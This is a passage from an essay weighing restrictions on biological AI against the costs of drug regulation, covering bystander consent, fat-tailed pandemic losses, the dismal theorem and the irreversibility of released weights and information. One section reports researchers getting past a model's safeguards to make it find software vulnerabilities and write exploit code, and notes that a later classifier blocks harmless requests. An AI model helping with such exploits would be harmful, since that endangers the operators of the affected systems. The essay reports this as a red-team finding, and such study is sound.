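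In 2016 the FDA asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to help it rethink how it judged opioids, including how to account for their wider effects in approval decisions, according to the National Academies. The resulting report, *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), says that many lawfully dispensed opioids end up with people they were not prescribed for, and that the harm extends to families and communities. Under the report's proposed framework, according to Applied Clinical Trials, companies would weigh pain relief for the patient against abuse and illicit use of the drug. Their trials would also collect reports from members of the patient's household, since patients underreport misuse.

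The FDA had acted on similar reasoning a month before the report came out. In June 2017 it asked the drug company Endo to stop selling Opana ER, a long-acting form of the opioid oxymorphone. Endo had made the pills harder to crush and snort in 2012, and many people who misused them began injecting them instead. In one rural part of Indiana, doctors diagnosed HIV in 181 people within about a year, and nearly nine in ten said they had injected the drug. The FDA's outside advisers had voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks. The agency had never before sought to remove an opioid from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse.

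Patients who took Opana ER as prescribed lost it because other people misused it, and the virologist has much the same complaint. The patients could switch to other opioids, so they probably lost little. Most of the people who caught HIV had chosen to inject the drug, though not to be infected, whereas an engineered virus would also kill people who had taken no risk.

The rules on controlled drugs are closer to restrictions on biological AI because they have hindered research. A 1970 law sorts drugs that people might abuse into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs, such as LSD, that the government believes have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. A scientist who wants to study one must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration and store it securely. From 1968 until 2021, the only legal source of cannabis for American researchers was a single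 farm at the University of Mississippi. A drug generally leaves Schedule I when there is evidence that it works as a medicine, but being in Schedule I makes that evidence slower and more expensive to collect. Nobody knows which treatments this has delayed, or by how long.

Drug law already overrides the patient's freedom when other people are at risk, even though this places some burden on patients and research. Critics of biosecurity restrictions can fairly point to that burden, but protecting third parties is an established part of drug regulation.

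### Patients who never agreed to wait

A patient who dies because a restriction delayed a cure did not agree to the restriction. If lack of consent were enough to make a policy wrong, both imposing the restriction and allowing the risk would be wrong. People who favour caution therefore need another reason to think that a death from an engineered virus counts for more than a death from a disease that research could have cured.

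One possible reason is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that if there is no moral difference, nobody should object to bombing civilians whenever it would reduce total deaths in a war, and people should be outraged at the failure to save millions of children from malnutrition and measles. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, believe there is no difference, while almost all of their opponents believe there is one.

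A restriction can do more than let disease take its course, so it is not always easier to justify than a release, even if doing harm is worse than allowing it. A passer-by who keeps his rope to himself allows a drowning swimmer to die, but one who cuts a rope that somebody else has thrown does something worse. When the FDA stops a willing company from selling a lifesaving drug to a willing patient, it is closer to cutting the rope, and so is a government that forbids an AI company to help virologists. A company that decides what its own model will answer is only withholding its own rope. This can still be wrong, especially if the company could help with little sacrifice and without endangering anyone, but it is easier to defend.

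The harm from releasing a model is also indirect, because someone other than the company has to choose to spread a virus. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), from the American government's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), summarises a workshop on research that endangers outsiders. At the workshop, Seema Shah, a professor of medical ethics, raised the legal idea of an intervening cause, a person who acts between the first person and the victim. An intervening wrongdoer takes much of the blame, but a seller who could easily have foreseen the crime keeps some of it.

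The distinction between doing and allowing therefore gives moderate support to voluntary restrictions, which make up most of the current restrictions in the United States, and less support to a government ban. It could support a ban only if contributing to a stranger's crime were worse than blocking a rescue, which is far from obvious. Most philosophers who accept the distinction also think it can be outweighed when enough lives are at stake.

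### Bystanders in medical research

Medical researchers face a version of this problem in human challenge trials, in which healthy volunteers agree to be infected so that researchers can study a disease or test a vaccine. According to UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, challenge trials helped produce vaccines for smallpox and yellow fever, and one malaria study paid its volunteers $2,300 for about 40 days of observation. Unlike the volunteers, the people they might infect, whom bioethicists call bystanders, have not consented or been paid.

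In 2017 the National Institutes of Health asked a group of experts whether it should fund a Zika challenge trial. Zika usually causes mild illness in adults, but it can badly damage a fetus. According to the OHRP summary, the group thought the danger to volunteers was acceptable, since they would consent and could stay in confinement. It was more worried about their sexual partners, other contacts and unborn children, because nobody knew how long a volunteer would remain infectious. The group wanted the risk to bystanders to be near zero, as it had been in earlier challenge trials, and the researchers could not guarantee that. The trial's likely benefit was also limited, because the companies developing vaccines did not plan to wait for its results. The group advised against the trial.

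Three years later, recommendations on COVID-19 challenge trials were less strict. They asked researchers to minimise the risk to third parties, keep it reasonable relative to the value of the research and stay below an upper limit. Such inconsistency is common. In *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, Nir Eyal and his co-authors found that some guidelines hardly consider bystanders, while others protect them more than they protect the volunteers. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* points out that American rules set no specific limit on the risk to people outside a study and do not require their consent.

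Whether a bystander should have something like a veto depends on what consent is for. Shah argued at the workshop that there is no good moral distinction between a bystander and a research subject who has not consented, since neither had a chance to refuse. Walen (2020), in *Using, Risking, and Consent*, disagrees. Researchers use their subjects to get results, so they normally need the subjects' permission before exposing them to serious risk. They do not use bystanders, whose infection would contribute nothing to the study, so Walen thinks a bystander's lack of consent is a weaker objection. If he is right, the potential victims of a misused AI system have less of a veto than research subjects do, because their deaths would not contribute to any cure the system helps produce.

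Frowe (2019), in *Bystanders, Risks, and Consent*, criticises proposals that set a very low limit on bystander risk however much good a trial might do. A fixed limit of one death in a million would apply equally to a cold remedy and a malaria vaccine. Frowe argues that the permissible risk should depend on what the trial could achieve, and that researchers do not always need bystanders' consent. Another speaker at the OHRP workshop, Holly Fernandez Lynch, pointed out that a near-zero limit gives bystanders more protection than people whom researchers enrol without consent, who may face risks comparable to those of daily life. The philosopher Jonathan Herington argued that cancelling a challenge trial may just move the risk onto people who live with the disease, which is the drug lag argument.

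This literature needs some adjustment to apply to AI. Jonathan Kimmelman, who helped start the discussion, defined bystander risk as harm that follows directly from research activities, "as opposed to the knowledge such research activities generate". His definition covers a volunteer who infects his wife or a virus that escapes from a laboratory. It excludes harm by a terrorist who learns a technique from a published paper, and most of the concern about biological AI is about harm of that kind. Kimmelman wanted to keep review boards' work manageable, and federal rules already discourage the boards from considering the long-range effects of new knowledge. The exclusion may be sensible for a hospital committee, but the terrorist's victims are as entitled to protection as other bystanders.

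*The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research* (Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson, 2015) discusses experiments that create new strains of influenza likely to be dangerous and to spread between people. These experiments may have no human subjects and so fall outside the usual ethical rules. The paper argues that two requirements from the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 statement of research ethics, should apply anyway. The research must promise valuable results that nobody could get by other methods, and its risks must be in proportion to its humanitarian benefit. The paper is concerned with accidents, but both requirements could also apply to an AI system that gives out dangerous information. They would rule out some uses without giving outsiders an absolute veto, because the second explicitly allows benefits to justify risks.

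### Small risks to everyone

A right never to face a risk from other people would forbid driving, so nobody can insist on zero risk. But weighing total benefits against total harms could justify letting one person die to give millions of people a trivial benefit. Contractualists try to avoid this by comparing individual complaints instead of totals, because they believe a rule must be justifiable to each person it affects. They disagree about whether to assess complaints before or after chance determines who gets hurt.

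Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* discusses a case invented by the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other protects 99.9% of the children completely, but the rest die. Each child has good reason beforehand to prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of death to a certain disability, so ex ante contractualists, who judge by prospects, choose the second vaccine. About 1,000 children then die, and each has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg would have had. Rüger argues that contractualists should judge by outcomes instead.

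The ex ante view has stranger results when one person's fate is known in advance. In a case from *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, the authorities must release a hazard over either Florida or California. Bob Johnson would lose his leg if they chose Florida, while each of forty million people would face a small risk of death if they chose California. If one death is expected, each Californian's risk is one in forty million, which gives each of them a much weaker complaint than Johnson's. The ex ante view therefore favours releasing the hazard over California, even though somebody will probably die to save Johnson's leg.

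A patient dying of a disease that AI-assisted research might soon cure is in a similar position to Johnson. Loosening a restriction might save him while adding only a tiny risk for everyone else. But a one-in-ten-million risk to each of eight billion people means 800 expected deaths. Anyone who thinks the authorities should spare the unlucky Californian should hesitate to loosen the restriction to save one patient.

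Most people who would benefit from faster research are not ill yet. When a government or company sets a restriction, nearly everyone has some chance of dying in an engineered pandemic and some chance of later dying of a disease that faster research would have cured. For these people, the ex ante test is whether the restriction lowers their own total risk. This is close to the test in the welfare argument, but each person can apply it on her own behalf. The public is then a little like the cancer patient, since the same people stand to gain and lose, but no one has asked for their consent.

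The gains and losses would still be uneven. Herington warned that the risks of research often fall on people already worse off, while the benefits go to the better off. Someone in a poor country may wait years for a new medicine, or never get it, but an engineered virus could reach him in weeks. He has more reason to accept the restriction than a patient in a rich country who would be among the first to get the medicine.

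## Rare catastrophes and fat-tailed losses

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in October 1957 as a sedative, and doctors there and in dozens of other countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. In November 1961 a Hamburg paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, warned that the drug was causing the defects, and its manufacturer took it off the German market within days.

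The harm from Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999, was less visible because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway. Roughly 20 million Americans had taken it before its maker withdrew it in 2004. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

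Vioxx and thalidomide were two of the worst drug disasters on record, but the harm from both was bounded. Vioxx caused heart attacks only in people who took it, and thalidomide harmed only children whose mothers had taken it. The number of victims grew roughly in proportion to the number of patients. Early cases also gave some warning, although doctors took four years to see the pattern with thalidomide. The second assumption behind the drug lag argument is that the harm of a bad approval is bounded and can be estimated, which is fair for most drugs.

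Unlike a drug, a contagious pathogen spreads to people who never chose to take it, and each of them can infect others. Early cases still give warning, but they also cause later cases.

### How a fat tail works

Suppose an outbreak has killed 1,000 people, and there is a 71% chance that the death toll will double before anyone contains it. After each doubling, there is a 71% chance of another. About half of such outbreaks kill at least 4,000 people. About 3% double at least ten times and kill at least a million, and about one in a thousand double at least twenty times and kill at least a billion.

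The Pareto law, named after an economist who used it to describe incomes, puts this in a formula:

chance of a loss above x = (m / x)^a

Here m is the smallest loss the law covers, and a sets how quickly the chance of exceeding a loss falls as that loss grows. With m = 1,000 deaths and a = 0.5, the formula matches the outbreak above. For instance, the chance of more than 100,000 deaths is the square root of 1/100, or 10%.

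Losses like these are fat-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events largely determine their average. Contagion tends to produce fat-tailed losses because it compounds. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that an epidemic's growth rate can be thin-tailed, with no extreme values, while the number of deaths is fat-tailed. A slightly faster growth rate makes little difference to the death toll in the first week but an enormous difference after six months.

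A fat tail is easy to mistake for a thin one in ordinary data. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions for global warming, one thin-tailed and one fat-tailed (Pareto). Both give roughly a 10% chance of warming of 4.5°C or more. The chance of 20°C or more is 0.0045% under the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7% under the Pareto distribution, nearly 400 times as high.

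In the outbreak example, the median is about 4,000 deaths. If nothing limits the size of an outbreak, the average is infinite, as it is for any Pareto law with a at or below 1. But an outbreak cannot kill more people than are alive, so it makes sense to rule out tolls above 8 billion. When a is 0.5, the average is then the square root of the product of m and this cap, or about 2.8 million deaths.

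Now suppose an expert is confident that no outbreak could kill more than 80 million people, because governments would close borders and develop vaccines long before that. The median hardly changes, but the average falls to about 280,000. The table shows the results for other values of a.

| a | Chance that the toll doubles again | Median deaths | Average, cap of 8 billion | Average, cap of 80 million |
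|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 4,000 | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| 0.62 | 65% | 3,100 | 680,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 2,000 | 16,000 | 11,000 |
| 1.5 | 35% | 1,600 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The choice of cap hardly matters at a = 1.5, but at a = 0.5 it changes the average tenfold, and nobody is likely to collect enough outbreak records to settle which cap is right. With the higher cap, only about one outbreak in 300 kills more than 80 million people, yet those outbreaks account for nine-tenths of the average. Even if the higher cap were right, a historian with a perfect list of 72 outbreaks would have about a four-in-five chance of finding none that large, and might reasonably conclude that the lower cap was right.

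This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to set an approval threshold as Isakov and his co-authors did for drugs. Their method requires a value for R, the harm of a wrong approval relative to that of a wrong rejection. In the simplified version of their model, the best rule rejects 23% of working products when R is 10, 51% when R is 100, and 79% when R is 1,000. So two people who agree about everything except the worst case could disagree about whether to reject most of the working products.

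### What past epidemics suggest

The numbers above are invented, but researchers have tried to estimate the real ones. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects death tolls for 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death, the plague of Justinian and the 1918 flu account for nearly three-quarters of all the deaths.

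A simple average of such data is unreliable because one more epidemic as deadly as the Black Death would change it so much. Cirillo and Taleb therefore fitted a curve to the 25 or so epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. An ordinary fit would allow an epidemic to kill more people than exist, so they first rescaled the death tolls so that the world's population corresponded to infinity, then fitted the curve and converted the result back. They estimated a at about 0.62. When they allowed for large epidemics that could happen but have not, the average rose from 4.9 million deaths to 7 million.

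Death tolls from the sixth century are mostly guesswork. "Tail risk of contagious diseases" tests whether this matters by altering every figure at random by up to 20%, and separately by dropping up to seven epidemics at a time. In both tests the tail exponent, a, stayed below 1, which implies an infinite average death toll unless deaths are capped. The first test looks too gentle, since the paper's own range for the plague of Justinian runs from 25 million deaths to 100 million, though the paper reports that the conclusion also holds with all the low estimates or all the high ones. The small number of large epidemics creates more uncertainty. The range within two standard errors of the paper's estimate of a is about 0.4 to 1.7. The paper concedes in a footnote that more data might show a finite average even without a cap.

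Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution explained them equally well. This distribution arises when many random factors multiply together, and it has a long tail but always a finite average. The power law held only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. Even then, the estimate of *a* kept rising as he raised the cut-off, which should not happen if the data follow a single power law. When he simulated 72 epidemics from a log-normal distribution, he could not distinguish the results from the historical data.

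Corral is right that the data do not prove a power law, but his alternative is hardly more comforting for policy. With the values he fitted, the average epidemic would kill about 25 million people, and more than half of that average comes from epidemics that would kill more than 8 billion. Excluding those impossible cases still leaves an average of about 11 million. The average is finite in theory, but it still depends on assumptions about events that nobody has seen.

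*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani et al., 2021) measures the intensity of epidemics from 1600 onwards, defined as deaths divided by the world's population and by the length of the epidemic. Dividing by population allows a seventeenth-century plague to be compared with a modern flu, even though far fewer people were alive then. Intensity also followed a power law in its tail, with a = 0.71. The paper combines this result with how often epidemics started in different periods, and estimates the chance of a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 at about 2% in any year. Intensity and total deaths are different quantities, so the two values of a are not strictly comparable, but the similar shape of the distribution in a larger and more recent set of epidemics is some reassurance.

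Cirillo and Taleb's list, which stops in April 2020, gives COVID-19 a toll of 133,500 deaths. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic had led to about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021.

All of this concerns natural epidemics, which are an imperfect guide to deliberate ones. Natural selection favours viruses that spread, and killing the host quickly often limits spread. An attacker could combine traits that rarely occur together, or release a virus in several cities on the same day, which would make the tail worse than the historical one. But a designed virus might fail to spread between people, whereas a virus that starts a natural pandemic can already do so. Few deliberate attacks are on record, and their results differ widely. Japan's army spread plague in China during the Second World War and killed thousands of people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed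 anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and harmed nobody, because it had used a vaccine strain.

The historical data are good evidence that a contagious agent *can* cause losses with no typical size. But they are a poor basis for estimating how large the average deliberate attack would be, and they contain no information about how often one would happen.

### The dismal theorem

If the average loss depends on a guess about the worst case, cost-benefit analysis may not work at all. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), and he called the result the dismal theorem. His argument has roughly four steps.

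1. An analyst values a policy by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.
2. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In the formula that economists usually use, its value grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero.
3. Nobody knows the true spread of possible outcomes, so the analyst has to estimate it from limited data. Even if the outcomes themselves are thin-tailed, uncertainty about their spread gives the analyst's forecast a fat tail.
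4. In that tail, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability falls. The expected benefit of reducing the risk is therefore infinite, and society should give up nearly everything it has to reduce it slightly.

Weitzman did not want anyone to do this. He argued that more data on ordinary outcomes do not help much, because the answer depends on extremes that lie outside all experience. An analyst can remove the infinity by assuming a limit on the damage, but the result then depends on that limit, as in the outbreak example. He thought an analyst could legitimately avoid this problem only with strong prior knowledge that total damage is limited, for instance because a risk threatens only a small part of what a society owns.

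The FDA has that kind of knowledge about a drug, but no one has it about a pathogen that does not exist yet.

Weitzman listed biotechnology and pandemics among half a dozen dangers that might be comparable to climate change, but he thought climate change was worse and admitted that this was little more than intuition. His one biological example was genetically modified crops. He reasoned that countless mutations have arisen in nature over millions of years, so a gene that humans chose for their own convenience is unlikely to take over in the wild. This reasoning is much weaker for a virus designed to spread, but it still suggests that dangerous genetic combinations are hard to find, because otherwise evolution would have produced more of them.

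William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, objected to several of the steps. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) considers a killer asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. The theorem implies that if zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in a hundred billion billion. Nobody thinks that, and societies tolerate tiny risks of total disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

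Nordhaus also distinguishes two ways in which tails can matter. His example is deciding how far from a fault line to allow building. Planners might set a distance of 100 metres based on the worst earthquake in 100 years, then do the same for the worst in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the recommended distance levels off, the tail matters but the planners can still find a best policy. If it keeps growing, there is no best policy. Nordhaus argues that the second case arises only under very strong assumptions. He looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found a tail much too thin to produce that case.

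That evidence does not apply very well to pandemics. The exponent was about 4 for the falls in output and 0.62 for epidemic deaths. A lower exponent means a fatter tail, so although the two measure different things, epidemic deaths are clearly more prone to extremes. But Nordhaus also argues that a tail matters to a decision only if the decision can change it, and that applies fully to pandemics. An asteroid that might destroy the world is irrelevant to policy if no policy could stop it, however large the expected loss.

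The size of the worst pandemic is therefore not by itself an argument for any particular restriction on biological AI. Suppose that most of the expected deaths come from governments with their own weapons laboratories, and that a safety classifier stops only amateurs whose attacks would have killed a few dozen people. The classifier would then do nothing to reduce the risk of the worst pandemics, and it would be a mistake to cite a billion deaths in its favour. But if AI lets a small group do what previously took a government laboratory, the classifier does reduce that risk. The case for restrictions depends on which scenario is closer to the truth, and therefore on how much uplift AI provides.

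Pindyck objects that the value of an extra dollar cannot be infinite. It might be as high as the value of a life, or many times that if the catastrophe also prevented future generations from existing, but it has some limit. With a limit, the expected benefit of preventing warming is finite, and the thin-tailed distribution sometimes gives a larger benefit than the fat-tailed one. In his basic example, this happens whenever the damage reaches its maximum at any level of warming up to nearly 10°C, because the thin-tailed distribution puts more weight on outcomes that are bad but not extreme. So knowing that a risk is fat-tailed is not enough to decide how much to spend on it.

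He adds that efforts to prevent different catastrophes draw on the same money. If people would pay 10% of national income to avoid any one of twelve catastrophes, they cannot pay 120% to avoid them all. His list of catastrophes that compete with climate change for funding includes a biological attack and an uncontrollable "mega-virus". Supporters of biosecurity have to meet the same standard he applies to climate policy by showing what a restriction costs and how much risk it removes.

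Weitzman (2009) had already replied to an earlier version of Nordhaus's critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He says that he is committed to the basic ideas rather than the particular mathematics. He argues that even if losses have a limit, it may be something like the value of civilisation, and a calculation that depends on such a number is still fragile. That seems right. Nordhaus and Pindyck refute the infinite expected loss, and with it the conclusion that society should pay almost any price, but they do not establish what the limit is.

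Critics also argue that the theorem, if valid, would apply to too many risks. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* objects that biology and technology are even less predictable than the climate, so anyone who accepted the theorem would face an endless list of infinitely bad outcomes. It also argues that people could change course if the climate began to warm quickly. A pandemic allows much less time for that. COVID-19 reached most of the world within about three months.

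### When to plan for the worst case

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, has argued on both sides of this. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he attacked the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which regulators must block an activity until someone shows that it is safe. He argued that blocking an activity also carries risks, so the principle, applied consistently, forbids everything, including the precaution. One of his examples is the drug lag. A government can consider its drug rules cautious only if it ignores the patients waiting for new drugs.

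But in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein gives a limited defence of the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is a poor guide to ordinary life because, as the economist John Harsanyi observed, anyone who followed it could never cross a street. Sunstein thinks it can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, the worst one is catastrophic, and avoiding it neither costs too much nor creates a comparable danger elsewhere.

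The first two conditions fit engineered pandemics reasonably well, although people do try to estimate the yearly chance of an AI-aided attack. The third is more disputed. A rule that withholds only data on how to make viruses more transmissible probably meets it, but a ban on AI in biology would not, because it would also slow work on natural pandemics and every other disease. Sunstein's test therefore favours narrow restrictions over broad ones, and does not support the idea that a frightening enough scenario justifies any restriction.

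### Bets that can end the game

Suppose a gambler can bet at even money on a coin toss that she wins 75% of the time. If she stakes everything she has on each toss, her average wealth grows by half every round, and after ten rounds it is 58 times what she started with. But she has a 94% chance of being broke by then. The average comes entirely from the 6% of cases in which she wins every toss.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how much such a gambler should stake to make her wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. For this bet, she should stake half her wealth each round. She will then typically have between three and four times her original money after ten rounds, and she can never lose everything.

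The FDA makes many decisions, each with fairly small stakes. If it approves a hundred drugs and five turn out to do more harm than good, the other ninety-five can make up for them, and the agency can learn from its mistakes. Critics can therefore reasonably argue that it should take more risks of this kind. Most technologies are similar in that society can recover from their failures, and even after a bad nuclear accident it can build safer power stations. A technology that might end civilisation is different because no later gains could make up for the loss. Taking a hundred independent gambles, each with a 1% chance of ruin, leaves only a 37% chance of surviving them all.

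Kelly showed how to make wealth grow fastest, which doesn't imply, as people sometimes conclude, that expected values are the wrong guide when ruin is possible. Someone who cared only about average wealth would still stake everything on every toss. The argument does add a reminder to a count of expected deaths: extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it also prevents later generations from existing. An analyst could include that loss in the expected value, as Pindyck does when he counts the worst outcome as a multiple of a life.

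The ruin argument is also limited to the far end of the tail, meaning losses from which a society cannot recover. Experts disagree about whether a pathogen could cause such a loss. The Black Death killed something like a third of Europe's people or more, and European civilisation survived. An engineered pandemic that killed 100 million people would be one of the worst events in history, but it would not be ruin in this sense. Giving up a technology is also a gamble if that technology would have protected society from some other disaster.

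### Benefits can be fat-tailed too

That last point leads to the best objection to the argument above, which is that medical benefits are also very uneven. Most new drugs are modest improvements on old ones, while a few discoveries have saved enormous numbers of people. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use. If a restricted AI tool would have helped somebody stop the next natural pandemic, the losses from the restriction are fat-tailed too, and comparing the worst possible attack with the average lost drug would be unfair.

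A little algebra shows how far this goes. Let L be the average number of deaths in a severe pandemic. Suppose that a restriction lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate one by p, but raises the yearly chance that a natural one gets out of control by q, because defenders have worse tools. It also costs B lives a year through delays to ordinary medicines. The restriction saves lives overall if

(p − q) × L > B

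A larger L strengthens the case for the restriction only if p is larger than q. If q is larger, a larger L weakens the case, and the restriction fails the test however small B is. Fat-tailed losses therefore make the decision more important without settling whether the restriction is justified. People who cite a billion possible deaths in favour of a restriction are assuming that p is larger than q, and they need to argue for that assumption.

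There are some reasons to think that narrow restrictions would prevent more harm than they cause. An attacker needs to succeed only once, whereas many teams usually work on the same vaccine. Several COVID-19 vaccines were approved within a few weeks of one another, so losing any one team would have led to fewer deaths than the total number of lives saved suggests. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift their data restrictions for a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak, when defenders need the data most.

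There are also reasons to doubt this argument. Natural pandemics have killed hundreds of millions of people, while nobody is known to have died in an attack with an engineered virus. Many more scientists work on defence than on attack, so a restriction on everyone mostly affects those working on defence.

Better defences would also help against both natural and deliberate pandemics. In the outbreak example, suppose faster detection and vaccines cut the chance of each further doubling of the death toll from 71% to 50%. With the toll capped at 8 billion, the average would fall from 2.8 million deaths to 16,000, a drop of more than 99%. Preventing nine out of ten attacks would cut expected deaths from attacks by 90% but would not reduce deaths from natural outbreaks. Nobody has shown that any AI tool could improve containment that much. But some of the tools that might help, such as models that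 predict immune escape, are among those that biosecurity experts most want to restrict.

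## Drugs can be withdrawn, released information cannot

If a restriction on an AI tool does more harm than good, the company or government that imposed it can lift it. A harmful release can be harder to correct. The drug lag argument assumes that a regulator who approves something too early can correct the mistake later. That assumption holds fairly well for drugs, partly for hosted models, and hardly at all for open weights and published facts.

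### How long it took to withdraw Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. In November 2000 its maker, Merck, published a trial of about 8,000 patients in which heart attacks were about four times as common among those taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the FDA did not add the finding to the drug's label until April 2002. Doctors kept prescribing Vioxx until 30 September 2004, when Merck withdrew it worldwide. A second trial, testing whether the drug prevented growths in the colon, had found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo.

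Merck withdrew Vioxx more than five years after its approval and nearly four years after the first strong evidence of harm. Many of the heart attacks that researchers later attributed to the drug probably happened in those four years. But once Merck acted, pharmacies stopped selling Vioxx, and the drug cleared patients' bodies within days.

Drug withdrawals are thorough but often late, and the FDA can also be slow when it has to force one on a company. In 2011 it gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Results from a larger trial showed in 2019 that the drug did not work, but the agency did not withdraw its approval until 2023. People who want the FDA to approve drugs earlier and correct mistakes afterwards are relying on somebody to keep running trials and act on the results promptly.

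### Switching off Claude Fable 5

A company can withdraw a hosted model much faster than a drug. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

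The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day after a 19-day interruption. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds the interruption down to two weeks.

The cause was a cybersecurity problem unrelated to biology. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past the model's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that all of them, including the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but if it is right, the suspension prevented very little, because anyone who wanted this help could have got it elsewhere.

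During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Cato Institute complains that Fable came back with tighter limits and falls back on weaker models more often. Even so, the government took less than three weeks to reverse a suspension that may have been a mistake, whereas Makena stayed on sale for about four years after a trial showed it didn't work.

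Withdrawing a hosted model is less thorough than withdrawing a drug, however. Switching off the servers stops new answers, but users keep any dangerous instructions the model has already given them. A thief who had copied the weights could also keep using the model. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. These records might help it find out who received a dangerous answer, perhaps before that person used it, which is more than a drug company usually knows about its customers.

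A company can avoid some of this by starting with fewer users. While Fable was offline, the American government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Open weights and training data

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people download them to their own machines. The developer can later delete the original files, change the licence or publish a safer version, but anyone who has the old version can keep using and sharing it. The developer's classifiers do not run on those machines, and users can retrain the model to answer questions it used to refuse. The developer therefore has to make any useful safety decisions before publishing the weights.

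That makes training data especially important for open models. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes out of its training data and measured the effect. The model was much worse at predicting the sequences of these viruses than those of viruses that infect bacteria. Its predictions of how mutations affect proteins from viruses that infect humans were about as accurate as guessing. But once the weights are public, others can partly undo this exclusion.

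Leaving data out therefore gives more protection when the most sensitive data are also hard to get, which is one reason Pannu and her colleagues want access rules, Newsmax reports. The exclusion limits the model's help with those viruses for vaccine designers as well as attackers. If it turns out to be needless, the developer can train a new version on the missing data, but a developer that included the data and published the weights cannot take them back.

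### Information hazards

Published knowledge is the hardest kind of release to undo. Released model weights become less useful as better models appear, and running them takes hardware. But a virus's genome is a short text that stays accurate, and it may become more useful as laboratory methods improve.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this sort of danger an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause harm. It matters that the information is true, because a regulator can correct a company's false claim that a carcinogenic drug is safe, but no correction can make a harmful true statement harmless.

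Bostrom separates several forms of the problem, three of which matter most for biology:

- A data hazard lies in specific details. His examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a nuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard needs no details, because the general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. Merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it.
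- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. An attacker has countless options to consider, and experts who discuss the worst ones in public save him the trouble of searching.

How well withdrawal works depends on the type of information hazard. Removing a sequence from a database may do some good if few people have downloaded it, but an idea that fits in one sentence cannot realistically be withdrawn. Trying to remove information that poses an attention hazard can make matters worse, because people assume that a secret must be valuable. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He catalogues these hazards but does not try to weigh them against the benefits of information.

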